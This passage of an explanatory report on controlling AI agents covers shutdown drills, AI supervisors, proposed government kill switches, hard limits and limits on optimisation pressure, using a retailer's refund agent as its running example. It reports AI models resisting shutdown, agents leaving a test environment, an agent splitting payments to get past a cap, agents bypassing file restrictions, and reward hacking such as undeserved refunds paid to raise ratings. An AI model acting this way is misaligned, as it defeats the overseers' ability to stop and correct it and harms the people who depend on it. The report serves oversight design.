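- match every payment in the queue with an order, to confirm that they could sort out the valid ones.

The drill should include an agent that ignores the command, because in experiments some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. If every agent obeys, the retailer won't learn whether the payment service would refuse requests from one that doesn't.

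### Automated supervisors

In the refund example, a person took 90 minutes to notice the fault. A second AI model could supervise the agent by checking each payment before it goes out. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested such supervisors in a simulation of an online retailer's back office, where agents paid refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run, and did not know whether the run would otherwise fail.

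To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before it and let the agent continue five times with the supervisor's action and five times with its own. They took the difference between the two success rates as the effect. Without this comparison, a supervisor would get credit whenever an agent recovered by itself. The researchers also deducted 5 percentage points for each interruption, so a needless one counted against the supervisor even if it did no damage.

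The deduction implies a rule for when to step in. If a supervisor's corrections rescue 40% of failing runs and do no harm to the others, interrupting is worthwhile only if the chance that the run is failing exceeds 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. A less skilful supervisor should wait until it is more certain that the run is failing.

Five models supervised 87 runs, 62 of which had failed when the agents worked unsupervised. The test could not separate the two best supervisors, one of which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download. The weakest supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at a related task, in which a model sees a whole failed run and picks one action to correct. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor than with hindsight. With hindsight, a model knows the run failed and only has to find the mistake. A live supervisor has to decide whether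 there is a mistake at all, at an average of 17 checkpoints per run. The retailer should therefore choose a supervisor by testing how well it supervises live, not how well it finds mistakes in failed runs.

Even with hindsight, some failures are probably impossible to fix with a single correction, however good the supervisor. The best of 13 models raised the success rate of failed runs by 51.3 percentage points, but five of the 62 runs could not be repaired by any of the models.

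False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in use than in this test. Failures made up 71% of the runs the supervisors saw, but the agents had clearly failed only about 16% of their first attempts at such tasks. False alarms also add up over a long run. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of its employees' actions. If errors were independent, a supervisor with that false-alarm rate at each of 17 checkpoints would interrupt about 6.6% of runs in which nothing was wrong, and one with a 1% rate would interrupt about 16%.

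Even so, a supervisor as accurate as that classifier, which caught 83% of a small sample of overreaching actions, would help the retailer a lot. It would catch about 41 of the refund agent's 50 daily errors and wrongly flag about 40 correct decisions, so about half of its flags would be right, compared with 4% for the human reviewers. Those rates come from programming, and refunds may be easier or harder to judge. The retailer can limit the harm from false alarms by having the supervisor hold a payment for a person to check instead of cancelling it.

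Canale and Soulis studied unintentional mistakes by fairly small models. An agent that hid its actions would be harder to supervise, and a supervisor built on the same model as the agent might miss the same mistakes.

### Should governments have a kill switch?

Supervisors and drills help an organisation stop its own agents. Some legislators also want governments to be able to order a shutdown, even if the developer objects. Two US proposals are the most detailed.

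Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The incident gave the sponsors a strong argument for the bill but can't have prompted it, because the draft is dated 13 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

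After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use these powers. An appeal would not suspend the order, and ignoring it could cost the developer up to $20 million a day. Lieu cited unauthorised attacks by AI models as the reason the bill is urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

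The House bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but a law written for emergencies should make clear whether it covers such cases.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that only told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch was feasible, and did not impose one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, this power would apply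 when a company refuses to contain its system. The state could act before any harm occurred, whereas the House bill requires an incident first.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes limits on the proposed shutdown power. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger has passed. Developers could ask a court to suspend the order. The proposal is not yet law, and legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December 2026.

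The case for such a power is that a developer may be slow to stop a profitable product, while the people it endangers cannot stop it themselves. Neither proposal requires a universal switch, because each developer would only have to be able to stop its own models. Critics are right that no universal switch exists. Jason Rebholz, whose company sells tools for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that one is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet.

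His objection is stronger once a model is running on computers the developer does not control. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that California's own experts concede that such models are hard to disable. The report proposes that developers plan shutdowns with cloud providers, and that independent bodies regularly test whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Such tests could keep a model from spreading, but would not help once thousands of people have downloaded it.

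Critics also worry that a sudden shutdown would cause widespread disruption, because one model may run inside the software of hospitals, banks and thousands of smaller firms. The House bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. According to Al Bayan, California's report treats a full shutdown as a last resort. These provisions reduce the danger of a hasty order, though a backup helps only if it has been built and tested beforehand. Requiring developers to be able to stop their models is much easier to defend than giving a government the power to order a shutdown, because a mistaken order could itself cause widespread harm.

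For the retailer, an order against the company that supplies its model would be one more fault to plan for. The refund agent would stop without warning, and the simple program that pays only after a warehouse scan could take over. But the payment service would still make the payments in its queue, so the retailer's staff would have to freeze the queue themselves.

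## Setting hard limits on what a system may do

Staff can freeze a queue of payments only after they learn that something is wrong, whereas a hard limit applies from the start. Designers can limit how often a system acts, how much each action does, how much its actions add up to, how fast its behaviour changes and what it can reach:

| Limit | For the refund agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
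| Rate | At most 20 refunds a minute | A few very large refunds |
| Amount per action | At most €200 a refund | One large refund split into many small ones |
| Total exposure | No more than the customer paid for the order, and €1 million a day overall | Wrong refunds that stay within the total |
| Rate of change | No hour's total more than double that of the hour before | Payments that grow slowly for many hours |
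| Scope of access | Refunds only to the card that paid for the order | Refunds that the cardholder is not owed |

The limit, like the signal for a trip, has to sit outside the system it restrains, because an agent that can edit its own settings could raise it. The payment service should therefore refuse any payment over the limit, and the agent should not have permission to change the limit there.

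### The largest possible loss

With hard limits, a designer can calculate the worst case without knowing what will go wrong:

maximum loss = capped rate × largest amount × time to stop + amount already in flight

The time to stop is counted from when the fault starts, and the amount in flight covers actions that nobody can call back after the stop.

A cap of 20 refunds a minute leaves room for peaks, since normal demand averages seven. Without a cap, a runaway agent that paid 2,000 refunds of €80 a minute would cost the retailer €2.4 million in 15 minutes. With the cap, it could pay at most 300 refunds in that time, or €24,000. If the bank had already accepted another ten refunds, the loss would be €24,800.

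These figures assume that each refund is still €80, but a fault could change that amount. If the agent mistook cents for euros, an €80 refund would become €8,000, and 300 of those would again cost €2.4 million. Capping each refund at €200 and sending larger ones to a person reduces the worst case to €60,000, plus €2,000 in flight, which is within the €80,000 that the retailer can accept.

An agent can easily get around the ceiling by splitting payments. If the payment service refused an €8,000 refund, the agent could send 40 refunds of €200 instead, which would take two minutes at the capped rate. It could do this without being malicious, because the limit doesn't change its goal and splitting the payment is an obvious way to finish the task. The payment service therefore has to add up the refunds for each order and refuse any that would bring the total above the price the customer paid.

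A limit on the overall total caps the loss when a fault goes unnoticed for a long time. At 20 refunds of €80 a minute, the agent could pay out €2.3 million in a day. A daily limit of €1 million, a quarter more than the agent normally pays, would stop it after about ten and a half hours. That is still far more than the retailer wants to lose, so the daily limit is only a backstop.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: no limit on the total

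The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two airliner crashes, had a limit on each action but none on their total. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward, which made the control column feel too light in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to correct this, according to a review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

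In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* recounts that test pilots then found the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. One reason for the higher limit was that control surfaces have less effect at low speed, but it also meant that a false sensor reading could move the stabiliser about four times as far.

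Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could move the plane's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Indonesia's accident investigators found that this was much further than the original safety assessment had specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). They also found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees, or repeated false activations, in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten and found the result catastrophic.

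Each time MCAS activated, it moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of the stabiliser's current position. Pilots could move it back with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta, killing 189 people. False readings also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

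A Boeing engineer had foreseen this in June 2016, after MCAS activated repeatedly and caused trouble for a test pilot. The House Transportation Committee quotes the engineer as writing that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", though the engineer did not think this was a safety issue. Yet Boeing had already built a more limited version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

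Before the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, Boeing made these changes:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabiliser at a point where the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.
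- A monitor across the flight control computers shuts down faulty stabiliser commands, so safety after such a fault does not depend on the pilots' reaction time.

The limit on the stabiliser's position caps its total movement, which the first design did not do. It also suggests that when nobody can express the harm in money, a limit can be based on how much error the people in charge could still correct.

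### Limits on stockbrokers

The SEC's rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires hard limits for US stockbrokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), these brokers must systematically limit their financial exposure. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be mistakes.

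The SEC requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. A broker may use another company's software, but National Law Review reports that the SEC's staff expect it to investigate the software rather than rely on the supplier's assurances. According to Mondaq, brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

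The SEC penalised Knight Capital, whose account limit could not block orders, under this rule. More recent inspections by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, have found other weaknesses. Its summary of findings, *Market Access Rule*, describes firms with unreasonable thresholds and firms that let an exchange set thresholds for them.

FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes a system that began blocking orders only after it had accepted one that exceeded the customer's credit limit. A customer could therefore exceed the limit with one order of any size. To prevent this, a control has to add each proposed action to the running total before deciding whether to allow it. It also has to process requests one at a time, or two refunds that arrive together could both use the same remaining allowance.

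### Hard and soft limits on infusion pumps

Hospitals use infusion pumps to deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. "Smart" pumps check the rate against a library of limits for each drug. If a nurse enters a rate above a soft limit, the pump gives a warning, which the nurse can override. If the rate is above a hard limit, the nurse has to change it or stop using the library.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts for a sudden change of rate. Hard limits produced about 7% of all alerts but 68% of those that led staff to reprogramme the pump.

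The comparison favours hard limits partly by definition, since staff cannot override them and the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as leading to a change. The records don't show whether the original dose would have harmed anyone, or whether an override was wrong. Many overrides, such as those for planned dose increases, were probably sensible. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. But the figures suggest that a soft limit gives little protection when most of its warnings concern normal treatment.

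Estimates of how many errors smart pumps prevent vary greatly. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) cites a two-year intensive care study that credited the pumps with preventing 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most dangerous. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a hospital survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. The researchers judged that smart pumps without a link to the prescribing system would have prevented only one of these errors.

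Both results could be right. A limit can stop a tenfold overdose but not a wrong dose within the usual range or a normal dose of the wrong drug. The pump would need access to the prescription to catch those errors.

Nurses can also run a pump in "basic mode", which removes all of the library's limits. They did so for about 4% of the infusions that Souza and colleagues studied. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports 11–16%, and discussions with staff revealed that the library lacked many of the fluids they used. People are likely to go around limits that do not fit their work.

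### Choosing a limit and raising it

A limit should be high enough for normal work and low enough to keep the worst case acceptable. For the refund agent's rate, the retailer could find it as follows:

1. Collect records of normal operation, including the busiest days, and remove any known faults.
2. Find the lowest workable limit. If requests arrive at random, chance alone would bring more than 20 in one minute about once every 54 days.
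3. Find the highest acceptable limit by turning the loss formula around. With refunds of up to €200 and 15 minutes to stop, a loss of €80,000 allows 26 refunds a minute, or slightly fewer after subtracting payments in flight.
4. Choose a figure between the two. If the lowest workable limit is above the highest acceptable one, shorten the time to stop or lower the ceiling on each refund.
5. Test the limit on past cases and on likely errors.

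A cap can be tighter than a trip because reaching the cap does less harm. A trip at 20 refunds a minute would sometimes stop the agent for no reason, whereas a cap at 20 would only delay a refund or two until the next minute.

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* gives an example of the last step. Researchers in a neonatal intensive care unit studied past reports of wrong infusion rates, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with the correct rates and with two, five and ten times those rates. Such a test shows which errors a limit would catch before anyone relies on that limit. However, wrong rates accounted for only 21 of the unit's 601 reported medication errors, so even perfect rate limits would not have prevented most of the errors.

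Sometimes a genuine emergency requires more than the limit allows. A product recall that brought 35 refund requests a minute would leave 15 a minute waiting, or 900 after an hour. The retailer could raise the cap to 40, but the worst case would rise to €120,000. If it also assigned someone to watch the payments who could stop the agent within ten minutes, the worst case would return to €80,000. The retailer would do best to work this out beforehand and prepare a "recall" setting, because people under pressure may otherwise switch the limit off.

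The agent should never be able to raise its own limit, and neither should the staff whose targets suffer when refunds are slow. Someone else should approve any increase and record the reason, and the old limit should return automatically after a few hours. FINRA similarly wants brokers to document why they adjust a threshold and to make sure temporary changes revert.

A permanent increase in a limit is a design change and needs a new safety analysis. Boeing did not consistently do this for MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by the FAA and other countries' aviation authorities, found that the safety assessments had not kept up with changes to the function. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, but regulators can't properly judge a new limit from an analysis of the old one.

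### People who set the limits

Setting limits is more manageable than judging every action. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) proposes that people oversee fast systems by setting and adjusting a "safety envelope", a range of behaviour within which the system acts freely. Manheim argues that approving each action would give up the speed that makes AI useful.

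Some envelopes come with a proof that they prevent harm if followed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, requires a car to stay far enough back to stop even if the one in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys the rules, none will collide. Such proofs are possible only when designers fully understand how the system behaves. A stock market's circuit breaker doesn't require that understanding, but it guarantees much less. Manheim suggests a compromise in which software monitors the system's surroundings for changes and people decide whether to change the limits in response.

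His example is software that bans accounts for spreading propaganda. An attacker might design messages that teach it to ban the wrong people. If the software detected a sudden change in how suspected accounts behaved, it could stop, or stop learning from the new data, until a person had investigated. That person could take time to compare the change with other sources, and might find that it was part of a wider trend, not an attack. For the refund agent, a rise in requests for one product could prompt staff to check for a recall and then choose the recall setting, which would take one decision instead of thousands.

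Manheim calls the approach a stopgap and knew of no existing system that used it, so he offers no evidence of how well it works. It depends on detecting that conditions have changed, and a patient attacker could change them too gradually to be noticed. The people who set the limits may also give in to pressure. If colleagues complain about every delayed refund but nobody notices the losses that a limit prevents, they will tend to raise the limit. Manheim suggests that a regulator or industry body could control the envelope, which would help with this, though an outsider may know less about what the system needs.

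### What an AI agent can reach

The main access limit for AI agents is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's NCSC and its partners in four other countries recommend this and advise organisations to start with tightly bounded trials.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents, mostly ones that write code, misusing their access to files. In 207 of them, the agent did confirmed harm or someone demonstrated an attack. Where the reports made the extent of the harm clear, 42% of these cases involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where they made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable. Public complaints can't show how often agents misuse files, but these ones do show how weak limits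 fail:

- Instructions: in 38 reports the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the software had dropped the instruction from the agent's working memory during a long session.
- Limits on particular tools: in 77 reports the agent could get around a restriction on its file tools by typing a command instead.
- Filters on commands: in 52 reports a filter judged a command by its wording, although many differently worded commands can delete the same file.
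- Sandboxes: in 41 reports the sandbox blocked legitimate work, which encouraged users to turn it off, or left files inside it unprotected.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built the limits into the filesystem, the part of the computer that reads and writes files, so that they apply whichever command the agent uses. Their system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Users can adjust these permissions as the agent works, so they don't have to foresee everything it will need.

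The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, such as a command that also destroyed files. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still pending, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted users less. The tests were small, and the system's own developers ran them. A tired user may also accept the final changes without reading them.

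Holding back an agent's changes does not prevent harm that comes from what it reads. Once an agent has sent a password to an outsider, nobody can take it back, so the agent should not have been able to open the file containing it. The refund agent needs to know whether a customer paid by card, but not the card number, because the payment service can refund the payment using only the order's reference.

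## Limiting how hard a system pursues its objective

Caps on rate, amount and access limit what a refund agent can do, but they don't change its objective. Suppose the retailer trains the agent to raise the star rating customers give after each request. At first the agent improves by replying faster and explaining its decisions. Once those gains run out, the easiest way to earn another star may be to refund people who are owed nothing. Every payment would be under €200 and go to the right card, so no cap would block it. The retailer could add a rule against such refunds, but a system that searches hard for high ratings may well find something else the rules don't cover, so the alternative is to limit how hard it searches.

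### Goodhart's law

The rating is a proxy objective, useful only while it rises and falls with what the retailer actually wants. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of it. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

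- Regressional: a high rating is partly luck. If the retailer tries 100 versions of the agent and keeps the best-rated one, it probably keeps a good version that also had generous customers.
- Extremal: the link between rating and value breaks down at the extremes. Customers who give four stars are mostly people the agent treated correctly, but those who give five may be people it overpaid.
- Causal: quick replies get high ratings because easy cases are both quick and satisfying. Rushing the hard cases makes replies quicker without satisfying anyone.
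- Adversarial: the agent manipulates the rating itself, for instance by asking only happy customers for one.

Mild optimisation rarely produces the worst of these effects. Most of the ordinary ways to earn a high rating are good. Some exploit a flaw in the measure, but these are rare, so a weak search seldom finds them. A stronger search finds them and ranks them first. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

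### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy fails as a system optimises it harder. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an AI model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Finding out when such a proxy goes wrong would take a huge number of human judgements, so the OpenAI researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

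One way to optimise is best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The larger *n* is, the further the chosen answers depart from what the model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For best-of-*n*:

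KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that:

true reward = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

Here α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Both depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
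| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. Beyond about 148, extra answers make the result worse, and by 24 million the entire gain is gone. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

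Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000. This test is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to results they already had. The last row of the table is outside the range they tested.

For reinforcement learning, in which the model adjusts itself step by step to earn more reward, the formula was *d* × (α − β × log *d*). This method needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to the safe limit for another. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

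Luck alone would not make the curve turn down. If the true value and the noise in the proxy are independent and normally distributed, then on average:

true gain = gain in proxy score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is real, so further optimisation achieves less than the score suggests but never causes harm. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to extremal effects, in which the model's answers become unlike any in the proxy's training data.

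The experiment used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. The gold model may also share errors with its proxies that people would not make. The researchers did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their formulas might fail for systems that could.

### What later work adds

Many developers now train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the answers and found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Models trained this way often learn to favour longer answers. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

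Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. If *K* is below ln *M*, the developer is wasting data. Raising *K* much above ln *M* adds nothing to the achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. Because ln *M* grows slowly, doubling the data justifies raising *K* by only about 0.7, which for best-of-*n* means roughly doubling *n*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the achievable gain by only about 40%.

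Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a simplified model, then tested it using a gold model of 70 billion parameters in place of people and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The rule fitted far better than rules in which the gain grows with *M* or its square root. For the smallest proxy, a rule using ln *M* without the square root did about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly than that the exact formula is right.

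Two other theoretical papers examine how bad the outcome could be if optimisation continued without limit. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that controls two railway switches. One of the four possible settings makes the trains collide. A proxy could match people's preferences among the other three and still rank the collision first, and a perfect optimiser would then choose it. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can still lead to catastrophe. If people consider many outcomes perfect, the proxy must be wrong more often before a catastrophe becomes possible. The result shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

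*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. It proves that under certain conditions almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from the system's competence. For example, a clumsy coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get even one change accepted, so it would be unlikely to black out the grid. Under the same conditions, the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

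Finding that amount is difficult. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit based on principle. Gao and colleagues could plot the peak only because they had a gold model to check against. But a developer can often find the peak by increasing optimisation pressure in small steps and having people judge the results. This works if performance declines gradually and the developer can go back to an earlier version, but not if the first bad result is irreversible, which is the case that worries Maier and colleagues.

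### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common way to limit optimisation is to charge the system for departing from its starting behaviour. During training, the model then maximises:

expected proxy score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger λ keeps the model closer to where it began. Aouad and colleagues describe keeping a model within a KL limit as the consensus approach.

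Early stopping is even simpler, since the developer just ends training before the true reward falls. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It did not produce a better model at any given KL divergence, though they caution that other training settings might give a different result.

Both methods need someone to choose the limit. The retailer could have staff check 200 of the agent's refunds after each round of training, without seeing the customers' ratings, and stop training when the share of correct decisions no longer improved. Collecting fresh feedback also helps, because a new proxy can learn from the kind of answers the improved model now gives. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the training into *k* rounds, each with a new proxy, would add β × *d* × ln *k* to the true reward. With β at 0.25 and *d* at 2, four rounds would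 add about 0.7. They derived the formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

A KL penalty has a more basic weakness. The divergence is an average, so it can stay small even if the model makes a very rare action thousands of times more likely. Suppose a flaw in the proxy gives a score of 1,000 to an answer that the starting model writes once in a million times, while ordinary answers score around zero. If training raises the frequency of that answer to 1%, the average score rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, which is less than the divergence from sampling two answers and keeping the better one. The other 99% of answers are no better than before, so the large rise in the proxy score does not reflect a real improvement.

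The proxy's errors are "heavy-tailed" if enormous errors are rare but still too common to ignore. In a 2024 paper, Thomas Kwa and colleagues worked out when such errors make a KL penalty fail. The errors in the reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models. A reward measured in money or clicks could have heavy-tailed errors, since a single fault can produce an enormous figure.

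### Satisficing and targets with two bounds

Another idea is to ask the system for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. The retailer might tell the refund agent to reach an average of 4.5 stars and not try for more.

The threshold removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't restrict how the agent gets there. If paying every claim would earn 4.9 stars, a satisficer might choose that extreme plan or honest good service, since both meet the threshold. It might even prefer the extreme plan if its designers also told it to be as certain as possible of reaching the target, because a wide margin makes success more certain. Similarly, a system that must produce exactly 100 parts could keep checking and recounting them forever to become slightly more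 certain of the number.

A target with an upper and a lower bound makes excess count as failure. Thermostats work this way, and so do many processes in the body, such as blood sugar regulation. If past audits show that the right share of refund claims to approve is between 90% and 97%, the retailer could set that range as the refund agent's target. An agent that paid everyone would then miss the target. But bounds limit only the quantity they apply to, so the agent could still pay the wrong people while approving the right share.

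Language models do not reliably stay within such bounds, even when they understand them. In *BioBlue*, a set of tests published in 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave models simple tasks that lasted many steps, such as keeping a quantity near a target or balancing several needs. The models often did well for a while and then drifted into maximising one quantity without limit. The tasks were deliberately artificial, but the result matters for oversight because this failure would not have appeared in a short trial.

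*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) offers related evidence from a simulation in which groups of AI agents shared a stock of fish for 12 months. Groups that took less than half of the fish in the first harvest kept the stock alive for the whole year. Those that failed typically took more than 70% and ran out within a month or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama and Qwen models failed. More capable models seem to do better, but all of these models are now old. Because the agents shared the stock, a collapse could be due to greed, a failure to coordinate or a failure to respect limits.

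### Constraints on cost and side effects

If designers can measure the harm they want to avoid, they can make it a constraint. The system then maximises its proxy subject to:

expected cost ≤ *c*

The retailer might let the refund agent pursue high ratings as long as wrong payments cost no more than €4,000 a day on average, which is what they cost now. But a limit on the average can still allow a disastrous loss on a single day. An agent that loses nothing for 99 days and €400,000 on the hundredth meets the limit, just as one that loses €4,000 every day does.

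A worst-case constraint requires the cost to stay below *c* in every case the designers consider possible. This rules out the €400,000 day but may also rule out almost everything useful, because some unlikely chain of events can make nearly any action costly. Designers can compromise by limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of days. For the second agent, that figure is €400,000, a hundred times its average across all days.

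All three versions depend on measuring the cost, which can be as hard as measuring the benefit. If the retailer counts only the wrong payments that its auditors find, the constraint rewards wrong payments that they miss. The measured cost is then a second proxy, which can fail in the same ways as the first. A hard limit at the payment service doesn't have this weakness, because the service can count the payments directly.

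Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so some researchers have looked for a penalty on side effects in general. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed, designers choose a set of extra goals, possibly at random. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. It only estimates how well it could achieve each of them after an action, and compares this with how well it could have done so after doing nothing:

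adjusted reward = reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve the extra goals

The idea is that breaking something usually changes what an agent can do later, whatever its goals are. Suppose the refund agent could settle a dispute quickly by deleting the order's record. Deleting it earns 2 points but changes the agent's ability to achieve the extra goals, such as correcting the stock count, by an average of 3. With the penalty weight λ at 1, the adjusted reward is 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent leaves the record alone. Gaining power also incurs the penalty, because an agent with more access is better able to achieve almost any goal.

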